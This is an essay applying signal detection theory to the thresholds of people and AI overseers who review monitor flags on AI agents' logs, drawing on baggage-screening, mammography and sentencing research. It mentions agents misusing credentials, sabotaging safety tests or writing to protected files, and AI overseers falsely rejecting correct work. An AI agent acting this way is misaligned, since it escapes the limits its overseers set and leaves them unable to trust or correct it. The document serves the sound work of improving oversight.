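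A reviewer who reads long logs is more likely to stop too soon. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each display as targets become rarer. Suppose a reviewer with a d' of 2 and a c of 0 starts to skim, misses the decisive lines in a fifth of the logs of real cases, and judges those logs as if they were harmless. The hit rate falls from 84 to 70 percent, while the false-alarm rate stays at 16 percent. The reviewer requires as much evidence as before but sees less of it, yet the formulas now give a d' of 1.5 and a c of 0.23, which look like lower skill and a stricter threshold. Asking the reviewer to lower the threshold would therefore be the wrong remedy.

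d' can stay constant despite a loss of this kind. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) asked 31 professional screeners to judge some images normally and others more leniently. Their d' fell under the lenient instruction, although only their threshold should have changed. d_a stayed constant when the researchers assumed that impressions of bags with prohibited items spread about 1.7 times as widely as those of harmless bags. The mammogram readings in Howard's thesis suggested the same ratio.

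With curves of those widths, a screener who became stricter and cut false alarms from 20 to 5 percent might see the hit rate fall from 84 to 70 percent. The measured d' would rise from 1.8 to 2.2 with no change in skill. If d' stayed at 1.8, the hit rate would fall to 58 percent, which would mean the screener had become worse at telling the bags apart. So the finding that d' barely changes when targets become rare is compatible with some loss of skill, perhaps from shorter searches.

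Rarity can also affect one kind of target more than others. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players may have been less familiar with the rarest items, so these figures don't separate skill from threshold. A reviewer who sees misused credentials every week and sabotaged safety tests once a year could similarly miss a larger share of the sabotage, and an overall hit rate wouldn't show it.

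### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways to reduce misses, including pairing searchers, forcing slower answers and adding a more common type of target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. That method inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among longer stretches of rare targets without feedback. Searchers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, which suggests that the bursts lowered their threshold and did little to improve their skill. Caruso and colleagues note that the lower threshold persisted when targets became rare again.

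Adding known positive cases isn't always worth the extra work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding them did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) kept cancerous white blood cells at 20 percent of the unlabeled images on a platform where people label medical images. They mixed in images with known answers, told labelers whether they had judged those correctly, and varied only the share of those images that showed cancer. Labelers missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabeled images when that share was half than when it was a fifth.

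A company that tests reviewers by seeding attacks among the flags and then telling them the answers is probably changing their thresholds as well as measuring them. If half of one team's seeded cases are attacks and a tenth of another's are, the teams' thresholds could diverge even though their ordinary flags are the same.

Voting may not correct a shift in threshold that all reviewers share. Epping and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which students knew that only 10 percent of the cells in a block were cancerous. On average, the students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells. Because this was more than half, a majority vote missed more of them as the number of voters grew from one to seven.

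### When a category widens

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found what looks like the opposite of the prevalence effect. In the simplest of their seven studies, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students, who then became more likely to call a purplish dot blue. This widening of a category as its examples become rarer is called prevalence-induced concept change.

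The category widened even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, when they told people to be consistent and paid them for it, and when the change was sudden. It narrowed when blue dots became more common.

In the study most like flag review, participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 experiments proposed in writing. For some participants, unethical proposals became rarer after the first 96, and these participants then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start. A flag reviewer who behaved like this would escalate more borderline activity, such as small unrequested edits, as serious misbehavior became rarer. The baggage experiments suggest that the reviewer would instead dismiss more of this borderline activity.

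### Whether people know how rare the targets are

Lyu and colleagues, including Wolfe and Levari, tested whether feedback explains the difference. They used the blue and purple dots again and cut the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 percent without telling participants. As blue dots became rarer, participants became stricter about calling a dot blue if they were told after each answer whether they had been right, and more lenient if they weren't. Their ability to tell the colors apart stayed largely the same in both conditions.

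They propose that people try to behave consistently but monitor different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, people can notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, so they may suspect that they have become too strict and try to compensate. With feedback, they can see that most of their errors are now false alarms, so they say "blue" less readily. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes supported this account. It also showed that people who had just finished the version with feedback stayed strict and didn't widen the category when the feedback stopped.

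Feedback may matter mainly because it reveals how rare the targets are. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and the main part of the experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalyzed had none either. But in both, the experimenters told people before each block how common targets would be, and people became stricter as targets became rarer. Levari and colleagues' warning told people that blue dots would become rarer but not by how much.

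Evidence from other tasks supports part of this reconciliation. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people look for a letter T among Ls. With feedback, they missed more targets at 20 percent prevalence than at 80 percent. Without feedback, misses didn't reliably change, but false alarms rose when targets were rare. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial increased the shift toward strictness by 0.97 standard deviations. Since the average shift was 1.80, people must have become stricter on average even in the studies without feedback.

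True widening of a category is less common in applied tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on cancer cells and road hazards in which withholding feedback removed the shift toward strictness but didn't reliably reverse it. Lyu and colleagues cite the same result for fingerprint examiners. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, did find a reversal, but Caruso and colleagues call it weak. People may be more likely to widen a vague category like "unethical" than a definite one like "gun", and misbehavior by an AI agent can fall into either kind. No one has yet tested this prediction directly on people who review agents' logs.

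### Longer accounts of the work and AI overseers

An explanation comes with a particular case, unlike rarity, which describes the cases as a group. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, tested how such explanations affect AI overseers. The paper is directly relevant to the automated investigators that now examine flags before people do.

In each of the 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that was supposed to meet several requirements. The restaurant either met them all or failed exactly one. When it failed one, the overseer always had a customer review that revealed the failure. Chen and colleagues varied the account of the assistant's work that came with the recommendation. Some overseers' prompts had no account, while others had a four-step summary or a check of each requirement. The most elaborate version added a claim that the assistant had verified one particular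 requirement, and this claim was false whenever the recommendation was wrong. They also varied whether each customer review was labeled with its restaurant's name. Five models made 4,551 usable judgments.

An elaborate account didn't persuade the models to accept bad work. They rejected 99.3 percent of wrong recommendations when there was no account and 100 percent when there was the most elaborate one. Three of the five, however, rejected much more correct work:

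| Overseer | False rejections without labels, no account → most elaborate | False rejections with labels, no account → most elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

The other two models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Without labels, false rejections rose from 22 to 30 percent for Opus 4.6 and from 26 to 37 percent for Opus 4.7, but these increases were too small to distinguish from chance.

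The models' stated reasons suggest that labels helped by identifying the restaurant each review described. Without labels, the models gave not knowing the restaurant as a reason for about 60 percent of false rejections. With labels, they never gave that reason, but in roughly half of the remaining false rejections they treated a lack of positive proof as a fault. Qwen's confidence barely differed between its errors and its correct answers, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

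Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts moved the threshold but did not change skill. However, hit rates so close to 100 percent are weak evidence about skill. Pooled across models without labels, d' was 2.42 with no account and 2.68 with the most elaborate one. The increase in false rejections should have lowered d' by about 0.5, but d' rose because the models missed about four wrong recommendations out of 285 with no account and none with the most elaborate one, which added nearly 0.8.

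For Qwen alone, the published values of c imply that d' fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. This would normally suggest a serious loss of skill, but Qwen may only have lowered its threshold for judging a recommendation wrong. If its d' had stayed at 2.2, its hit rate would have risen to about 99.99 percent. Qwen judged only 57 wrong recommendations in each condition, too few to distinguish that rate from 99 percent. Settling the question would require errors hard enough that the models sometimes miss them.

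### AI advice and human thresholds

Chen and colleagues used only models as overseers in that experiment and did not test people on the same tasks, but they cite earlier research in which decision aids shifted people's response bias without changing their sensitivity. Benk and Miller found the same result for AI advice on word puzzles, with the bias measure c 0.19 lower for bare recommendations and 0.34 lower for explained ones.

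If a shift of 0.34 carried over to flag review, a reviewer with a d' of 2 and a c of 0 would escalate 91 percent of real cases instead of 84 percent, and 25 percent of harmless ones instead of 16 percent. If only 10 of 1,000 flags were real cases, the reviewer would escalate less than one more real case and about 95 more harmless ones. This calculation doesn't predict what reviewers would do, because the shift was measured on a word puzzle, which carries no risk.

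It is uncertain whether explanations raise or lower the threshold for escalating a flag. The accounts in Chen and colleagues' experiment defended the work but made some models more suspicious of it. A monitor's explanation usually gives reasons for suspicion, while an agent's written reasoning may give innocent reasons for the same act. Reviewers who see both could become more or less likely to escalate, and their threshold might depend on whether they read the monitor's explanation or the log first.

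It is sometimes right to lower a threshold because of a monitor's output. Suppose the monitor gives a high score three times as often to real flags as to harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the reviewer's. By Bayes' rule, a high score triples the odds that the flag is real, so a reviewer with a d' of 2 should lower the threshold for that flag by ln(3)/2, or about 0.55. The threshold for a flag with a low score should rise. But the monitor and the reviewer usually use the same log, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If an odd command both catches the reviewer's attention and raises the monitor's score, a reviewer who lowers the threshold by the full 0.55 counts the same evidence twice.

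### Rare flags with one-sided feedback

Reviewers of AI flags probably get one-sided feedback, because investigators usually examine only the escalated cases. With a d' of 2, a c of 0 and 10 real cases among 1,000 flags, a reviewer would hear about roughly 157 false alarms and 8 confirmed cases, but not about the 2 misses. On Lyu and colleagues' account, this should make the reviewer stricter. That is an inference, since Lyu and colleagues gave participants feedback on every answer and list incomplete feedback as something still to test.

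A reviewer who never learns the outcomes of their escalations may keep their original threshold or gradually widen their definition of misbehavior. They could then end up with a different threshold from a colleague who does learn the outcomes, even if both started with the same training, skill and threshold. A company that compares reviewers should therefore record which of them learn the outcomes.

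The automated stages could also change the best threshold for reviewers. Suppose an AI investigator behaves like the pooled overseers in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so that longer written reasoning from agents raises the share of harmless flags it passes on from 39 to 60 percent, while it still passes on practically all the real ones. Reviewers would then receive about one and a half times as many harmless flags for each real one, and the best threshold for a reviewer with a d' of 2 would rise by about 0.2.

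A company can measure the effect of explanations by hiding them on a random half of its seeded cases. With 100 real and 100 harmless cases in each half, the standard error of the change in one reviewer's c is about 0.14. This is small enough to detect a shift of 0.34 in most reviewers, but usually not a shift of 0.19. Averaging the change over five reviewers reduces the standard error to about 0.06, which makes either shift fairly easy to detect.

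## Attempts to bring reviewers to a shared threshold

Sharing a threshold can mean that reviewers escalate the same proportion of flags, have the same criterion c, or weigh misses against false alarms in the same way. These are equivalent if the reviewers are equally skilled and receive the same mix of flags. If their skill differs, a company usually has to choose one.

Suppose two reviewers receive 19 harmless flags for every real one, and their company considers a miss 57 times as bad as a false alarm. Then β is 19/57, or 1/3, and the best threshold, c, is ln(1/3)/d'. A reviewer with a d' of 2 should set c at −0.55 and escalate 33 percent of harmless cases. A reviewer with a d' of 1 should set c at −1.10 and escalate 73 percent of them. Both will catch about 94 percent of real misbehavior. The second reviewer is applying the company's priorities correctly, despite appearing to escalate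 too readily.

The table compares the three senses when each reviewer receives 1,000 flags and the pair escalates about 1,093 in total.

| What the reviewers share | c and flags escalated, d' = 2 | c and flags escalated, d' = 1 | Real cases missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing of errors (β) | −0.55, 357 | −1.10, 736 | 5.8 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.82, 454 | −0.82, 639 | 6.4 |
| Escalation rate | −1.06, 546 | −0.58, 546 | 8.0 |

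To meet an equal rate, the more skilled reviewer has to become the more lenient of the two, which is the opposite of what the company's priorities require. The harm here is modest, and Chan and colleagues found almost none in their simulation of pneumonia diagnosis.

A shared weighing of errors is the best of the three goals but the hardest to check. Ordinary records are enough to calculate an escalation rate, whereas estimating c or β requires cases with known answers. This is probably why breast-screening programs mostly regulate rates.

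### Recall limits in breast screening

The English program's *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards* require each screening service to refer fewer than 9 percent of women for further tests at first screens and fewer than 4 percent at later ones. The more ambitious "achievable" levels are 7 and 3 percent. The standards set no minimum. According to *Breast screening supporting information*, the program lowered the first-screen limit from 10 to 9 percent based on the lower quartile of services' data for 2016 to 2019. That limit therefore reflects services' existing referral rates, not a comparison of the harm from a missed cancer with the harm from unnecessary tests.

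Screening units can meet the same upper limit and still refer women at very different rates. Northern Ireland applies the same limits to first screens. *BSP Annual Report 2023 24* (2026), from the region's public health service, HSCNI, reports that all four of its screening units met the achievable level in 2023/24, with referral rates ranging from 3.7 to 6.3 percent. If the units' readers are equally skilled and see similar women, that range corresponds to a difference of about 0.26 in c.

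Differences within a service can be larger. In the Scottish service that de Vries and colleagues studied, pairs of readers had recall rates from 1.4 to 7.9 percent, though some pairs read so few cases that chance accounts for part of the range.

Low recall rates also carry a risk. ecancer's *Fewer recalls associated with higher rates of interval breast cancers* quotes Dr. Burnside, who worked on a study of British screening, on the potential importance of setting and enforcing a minimum rate. *Breast screening*, the program's guidance on reading images, warns that services recalling fewer than 2 percent of women are more likely to have low cancer detection, and suggests that they check how many cancers appear between screens.

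For services above the limit, the guidance strongly advises arbitration of every recall, even when both readers agree, so fewer people set the final threshold. Diagnostic Imaging's *Double reading arbitration improves cancer detection mammograms* reports results for ordinary arbitration, which covers only disagreements. Among 805,206 women at 33 centers, at least one reader wanted to recall 6.19 percent, and arbitration reduced this to 4.08 percent. An arbitrator who sees only cases that at least one reader wanted to recall can't catch a cancer that both readers missed.

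The guidance also asks individual readers to find their place on a chart of recall rate against cancer detection rate, split into quadrants at the national averages. Readers who recall many women and find many cancers should review their false alarms, while those who recall few and find few should consider recalling more. These two groups could be equally skilled but have different thresholds. Readers who recall many and find few need a training plan, and the guidance suggests they sit in with colleagues who recall few and find many.

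This is a sensible way to roughly separate skill from threshold, and it uses only the results of recalled cases. But cancers are rare enough that chance can change a reader's position on the chart. A reader with 3,000 first readings over three years and a detection rate of 8 per 1,000 would find 24 cancers on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. About a third of readers whose true detection rate is average would therefore score at least a fifth above or below the average.

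### A strict quota in the laboratory

In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019) tested how a limit on recalls affects radiologists' performance. Five experienced radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, 20 of which showed cancer, three times, at least two months apart. They could recall as many cases as they wanted in the first session, at most 30 in the second and at most 20 in the third. Software kept count, and they could go back and change earlier decisions. The table gives the median results, with d' and c calculated from them.

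| Recall limit | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 19% | 1.7 | 0.02 |
| 30 cases | 65% | 8% | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| 20 cases | 55% | 5% | 1.8 | 0.76 |

The quota moved the radiologists' thresholds and left their skill almost unchanged. It also made their thresholds more alike. Individual values of c ranged from −0.35 to 0.25 without a limit, but only from 0.71 to 0.80 under the strictest quota. But under that quota the median radiologist missed nine of the 20 cancers, compared with four without a limit.

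Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues conclude that the quotas reduced performance, partly because the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.84 to 0.75. That fall is probably an artifact of the scoring. The radiologists gave confidence scores only to cases they recalled, so under a strict quota nearly all the cases tied at the bottom of the scale. Joining the single point for the strictest quota to the corners of the graph with straight lines gives an area of exactly 0.75. A second measure, which accounts for each lesion's location, didn't change significantly.

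A quota would be harder to use for AI flags. The radiologists could compare all 200 cases before choosing their 20, but a reviewer with a 30-minute deadline has to decide on each flag as it arrives. If agents began to misbehave more often, reviewers would also need to escalate more flags, which a fixed quota would prevent.

### Pairing strict and lenient readers

A service can also try to balance readers' thresholds against each other instead of changing them. Quinn and colleagues report that the English program's quality guidelines recommend pairing readers who have low recall rates with readers who have high ones, but add that a busy unit would find this hard to organize. The current reading guidance allows any two readers to work together, though ideally an inexperienced reader should have an experienced partner.

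In theory, pairing reviewers with opposite tendencies can help a lot. In the earlier example, reviewers A and B, with a third person settling their disagreements, escalated 45 of the 50 real cases and 86 harmless ones. If half of a larger team were like A and half like B, random pairs would escalate 44 real cases and 123 harmless ones.

Real readers seem to gain much less. *Optimizing the Pairs of Radiologists That Double Read Screening Mammograms* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2023) compared several pairing strategies with random pairing in data from Sweden, England and Norway, and found no significant difference in any country. For every 1,000 examinations in Norway, random pairs judged 84.1 abnormal and detected 6.3 cancers, while pairs chosen by the various strategies judged 81.6 to 88.1 abnormal and detected 6.1 to 6.8 cancers.

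This is probably because screening readers' thresholds differ less than A's and B's. If half the team had a threshold of −0.25 and the other half +0.25, pairing reviewers from opposite halves would prevent only about two false alarms per 1,000 flags and catch almost no additional real cases. An AI company should measure its reviewers' thresholds before it rearranges the rota.

### Training and feedback

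Carney, Abraham and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of an Educational Intervention Designed to Reduce Unnecessary Recall*, tried to change thresholds directly. Their one-hour online program showed US radiologists their own recall rate, sensitivity and other results beside those of their peers and national benchmarks. It then showed them how rare cancer was among their own patients and discussed how fear of malpractice suits might affect their decisions. The program thus addressed two factors in β, the odds that a case is real and the perceived consequences of a miss. Participants also wrote down goals for changing their practice.

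Of 196 eligible radiologists, 74 agreed to take part and 41 finished. The main comparison used clinical records for 22 radiologists who took the program early and 9 who took it later. The early group's average recall rate fell from 11.2 to 10.4 percent over 18 months. But after adjusting for differences among radiologists and patients, Carney and colleagues found that the early group's odds of recalling a woman rose 12 percent relative to the later group's in the first nine months (95 percent interval, 0 to 27 percent). The relative increase over the next nine months was 10 percent, which could be due to chance.

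The trial was small, but the adjusted results are hard to reconcile with a useful reduction in recall. At the most favorable end of the later interval, the odds of recall would fall by 4 percent, which would lower a recall rate of 11.2 percent to about 10.8. Health Imaging's *AR* reports that nearly 72 percent of the program's participants said they were considering changing their practice, but this made no visible difference to recall. The trial measured only the recall rate, so it can't show whether anyone's skill changed.

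Geller, Bogart and colleagues (2014), in *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation*, gave radiologists practice on difficult cases instead. They randomly assigned participants to a self-paced DVD, a one-day seminar with experts, or a control group, though people who couldn't attend the seminar moved to one of the other groups. The DVD and the seminar used the same 40 teaching cases, including 18 cancers. After each answer, the DVD showed whether it was correct, marked the important findings and explained why the woman should or shouldn't be recalled. Participants took one test before the training and another afterwards, usually three to nine months later. The averages below count a cancer as found only if the radiologist marked the right place, so d' is lower than it would be if based on the recall decision alone.

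| Group | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD (36 people) | 66.1% → 69.8% | 34.2% → 32.2% | 0.82 → 0.98 | 0.00 → −0.03 |
| Seminar (25) | 62.0% → 66.1% | 30.7% → 30.8% | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.10 → 0.04 |
| Control (40) | 65.5% → 65.8% | 35.9% → 32.5% | 0.76 → 0.86 | −0.02 → 0.02 |

All three groups improved, the controls perhaps because they also received feedback on their first test and had practiced with the software. These averages also don't account for the difference in difficulty between the two tests. In the adjusted analysis, the DVD group became better than the controls at finding lesions that an expert panel would have recalled, with no significant change in false alarms. That looks like a gain in skill, although the 95 percent interval only just excluded no effect. The seminar group became significantly more likely than the controls to recall healthy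 women, without a detectable gain in sensitivity, which looks more like a lower threshold.

Neither result shows whether radiologists moved closer together, but the published standard deviations are weak evidence that seminar participants did. The standard deviation of their false-alarm rates fell from 12 to 9 percentage points, while it stayed at about 14 in the DVD group and rose from 10 to 12 among the controls. Convergence is plausible because seminar participants saw how everyone else in the room had answered, and an expert then discussed the disagreements. With only 25 people, however, chance could easily produce the same reduction.

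Geller and colleagues measured performance only on tests, so it is unknown whether the DVD changed clinical decisions. Researchers have reported changes in practice after longer programs, but without control groups. Carney and colleagues describe one such program at Kaiser Permanente in Colorado that compared radiologists with published benchmarks and followed up on weak results, for instance by requiring second opinions until a radiologist improved. Within a few years, cancer detection rose without an increase in recalls, which suggests greater skill and not just a lower threshold.

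Another program targeted recalls specifically. Diagnostic Imaging's *Simple interventions decrease screening mammography recall rates* describes a study in which breast imagers first reviewed the outcomes of their own recalls and later needed a second radiologist's agreement for each new recall. The study included ten imagers, according to AuntMinnie's *Simple interventions reduce mammography recall rates*. Requiring a second radiologist's agreement would lower the recall rate even if every imager's personal threshold stayed the same.

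At a hospital trust in Bradford, England, Khan, Smith and Wason (2021), in *Incorporating adult learning theory into interventions to reduce recall rate*, found that readers had settled into two groups, one recalling fewer than 5 percent of women for further tests and one recalling more. Years of mentoring and regular interventions had not lowered the high-recall group's rate. The low-recall readers led the clinics that did the further tests, so they routinely saw whether their suspicions were right. Khan and colleagues therefore asked the high-recall readers to review images that they had recalled but two colleagues had judged normal.

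Colleagues may influence a reviewer's threshold more than training courses do. RAD Magazine's *Mammography reading* reports that mammogram readers who move between units sometimes change their recall rate to match the new unit's. This is a practitioner's impression, not a measurement, but it suggests that a team can develop a shared threshold without anyone deliberately setting it.

### Binding rules for judges

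US federal sentencing is a much larger test of whether rules can make different people decide alike. Guidelines that took effect in November 1987 scored the seriousness of the offense and the defendant's criminal history, and each combination of scores set a sentencing range in months. Judges had to sentence within that range unless they could justify a departure.

Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, compared judges who received similar mixes of cases. Before the federal sentencing guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months. In 1988 to 1993, under the guidelines, the gap was about 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The guidelines reduced the gap less in months than in percentage terms because sentences had become longer. Parole complicates the comparison because officials in the earlier period could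 even out some of the differences between judges by releasing prisoners early.

In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, used data on almost 400,000 defendants and found that disparities between judges doubled after the ruling. Before it, a judge who was one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.8 months to a sentence. After further rulings in 2007 strengthened judges' discretion, the figure was 5.9 months. The two studies used different measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that judges sentence more alike under a binding rule.

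Criminal sentences are amounts, not yes-or-no decisions, and have no known right answer, so nobody can calculate a judge's hit rate or d'. Comparing judges' average sentences also misses disagreements about particular cases, because two judges with the same average might differ completely on which defendants deserve longer sentences.

A serious objection to the sentencing guidelines is that they can reduce disparity by leading every judge to ignore the same relevant facts, which makes the sentences worse. In drug cases, the weight of the drugs largely determined the starting score, so a courier and an organizer could begin from the same point. The guidelines also discouraged judges from considering a defendant's age or family responsibilities.

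The same could happen with flags. A rule that reviewers must escalate every use of a credential the agent wasn't given would settle the case of the borrowed access key, but it would also send investigators every case in which an agent used a harmless test password from a project's public instructions. Rules can also shift discretion to other people. Yang found that prosecutors' choice of charges was probably an important source of the remaining disparity. Under a strict escalation rule, the discretion would pass to whoever decides which category a flag belongs to.

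### Rubrics, stated costs and regular tests

One of the less rigid tools available to an AI company is a written rubric, which can define misbehavior by what the agent did. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) does this for AI judges. In one test, an agent has to edit a file that turns out to be write-protected. The judge checks whether the agent did anything to make the protected content writable or to write it by another route, which leaves less room for interpretation than asking whether the agent overstepped. A separate judge scores how far the agent exceeded its instructions and how serious the consequences were, so that a trivial edit and a destructive one don't get the same label.

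The judge also marks positive verdicts that were hard to decide. Human reviewers could do the same, and the team could meet every few weeks to settle a few of these cases and add them to the rubric with the reasons. This would reveal unstated rules, such as the one about trivial edits that a human auditor applied. A rubric can't determine how sure reviewers must be that the agent did what the rubric describes. It also gives little guidance on kinds of misbehavior nobody has seen yet.

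Stating how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm addresses the first of those gaps. If a miss is 57 times as bad, a reviewer should escalate whenever the chance that a flag is real exceeds 1/58, or 1.7 percent. A figure like this would also remove the ambiguity of "conclusively" in OpenAI's pause rule. Somebody with authority has to choose the figure, and reviewers still have to judge the probability. Few people could reliably tell a 1.7 percent chance from a 5 percent one by reading a log, so two reviewers who accept the same figure may still escalate at different points.

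Regular tests with seeded cases can reveal differences in reviewers' thresholds. Feedback should include both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who hears only about misses may learn to escalate everything. The DVD trial suggests explaining each answer promptly, and the failure of the one-hour program suggests repeating the exercise. The mix of test cases should be chosen carefully, since a run of cases that warrant escalation can lower thresholds even without feedback. Small differences in c, the measure of a reviewer's threshold, will still go unnoticed unless the tests are large. Feedback can also teach reviewers which answers the company prefers, but it can't show whether those answers strike the right balance between misses and false alarms.

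### Converting ratings to a common scale

The remaining option is for reviewers only to rate how suspicious each flag is, while the company decides which ratings lead to escalation. One reviewer's 40 may be another's 60, so the company has to work out what each reviewer's ratings mean before it can apply a common threshold.

Suppose the two reviewers from the start of this section rate flags from 0 to 100. The company mixes in seeded cases and records each reviewer's average rating for real and harmless ones, along with the standard deviation. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio for a flag is

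exp[d' × (rating − midpoint) / standard deviation]

where the midpoint lies halfway between the reviewer's two averages.

| | Reviewer with d' = 2 | Reviewer with d' = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of harmless cases | 30 | 55 |
| Average rating of real cases | 60 | 75 |
| Standard deviation | 15 | 20 |
| Chance that a flag rated 40 is real | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Rating at which the chance reaches 1.7% | 37 | 43 |

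The first reviewer's midpoint is 45, so a rating of 40 gives a likelihood ratio of exp[2 × (−5)/15], or 0.51. The odds before review are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 0.51 gives odds of 0.027, or a probability of 2.6 percent. The same steps give 1.5 percent for a 40 from the second reviewer. With a central cut-off of 1.7 percent, the company escalates the first reviewer's flag and dismisses the second's.

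Software can apply a cut-off of 37 to one reviewer's ratings and 43 to the other's. The first reviewer will then escalate 33 percent of harmless cases and the second 73 percent, as the shared weighing of errors requires. If the company changes its view of how bad a miss is, it can move both cut-offs the same day without retraining the reviewers.

Escalating a fixed share of each reviewer's ratings, such as the top 40 percent, requires no seeded cases and corrects for reviewers who favor the high or low end of the scale. However, it forces all reviewers to the same escalation rate, regardless of skill.

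The accuracy of the conversion depends on the seeded cases. With 50 real and 50 harmless cases, the standard error of the cut-off is about 2 points for the first reviewer and 6 for the second, whose ratings separate the two kinds less clearly. If the seeded attacks are more blatant than those that occur in practice, the formula will assign too low a probability to a real attack that gets a middling rating. The company has to repeat the exercise because reviewers' use of the scale can drift, and it should estimate the odds before review separately for different kinds of flag.

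A central cut-off doesn't make less skilled reviewers better at reading logs. It also doesn't help if reviewers choose ratings to get the result they want, so the company should hide the individual cut-offs from them. Reviewers still need a way to escalate a flag that the formula would dismiss, especially when the agent has done something unlike any seeded case. They will use their own thresholds for such exceptions, so the company should record these exceptions separately and check how often each reviewer makes one.
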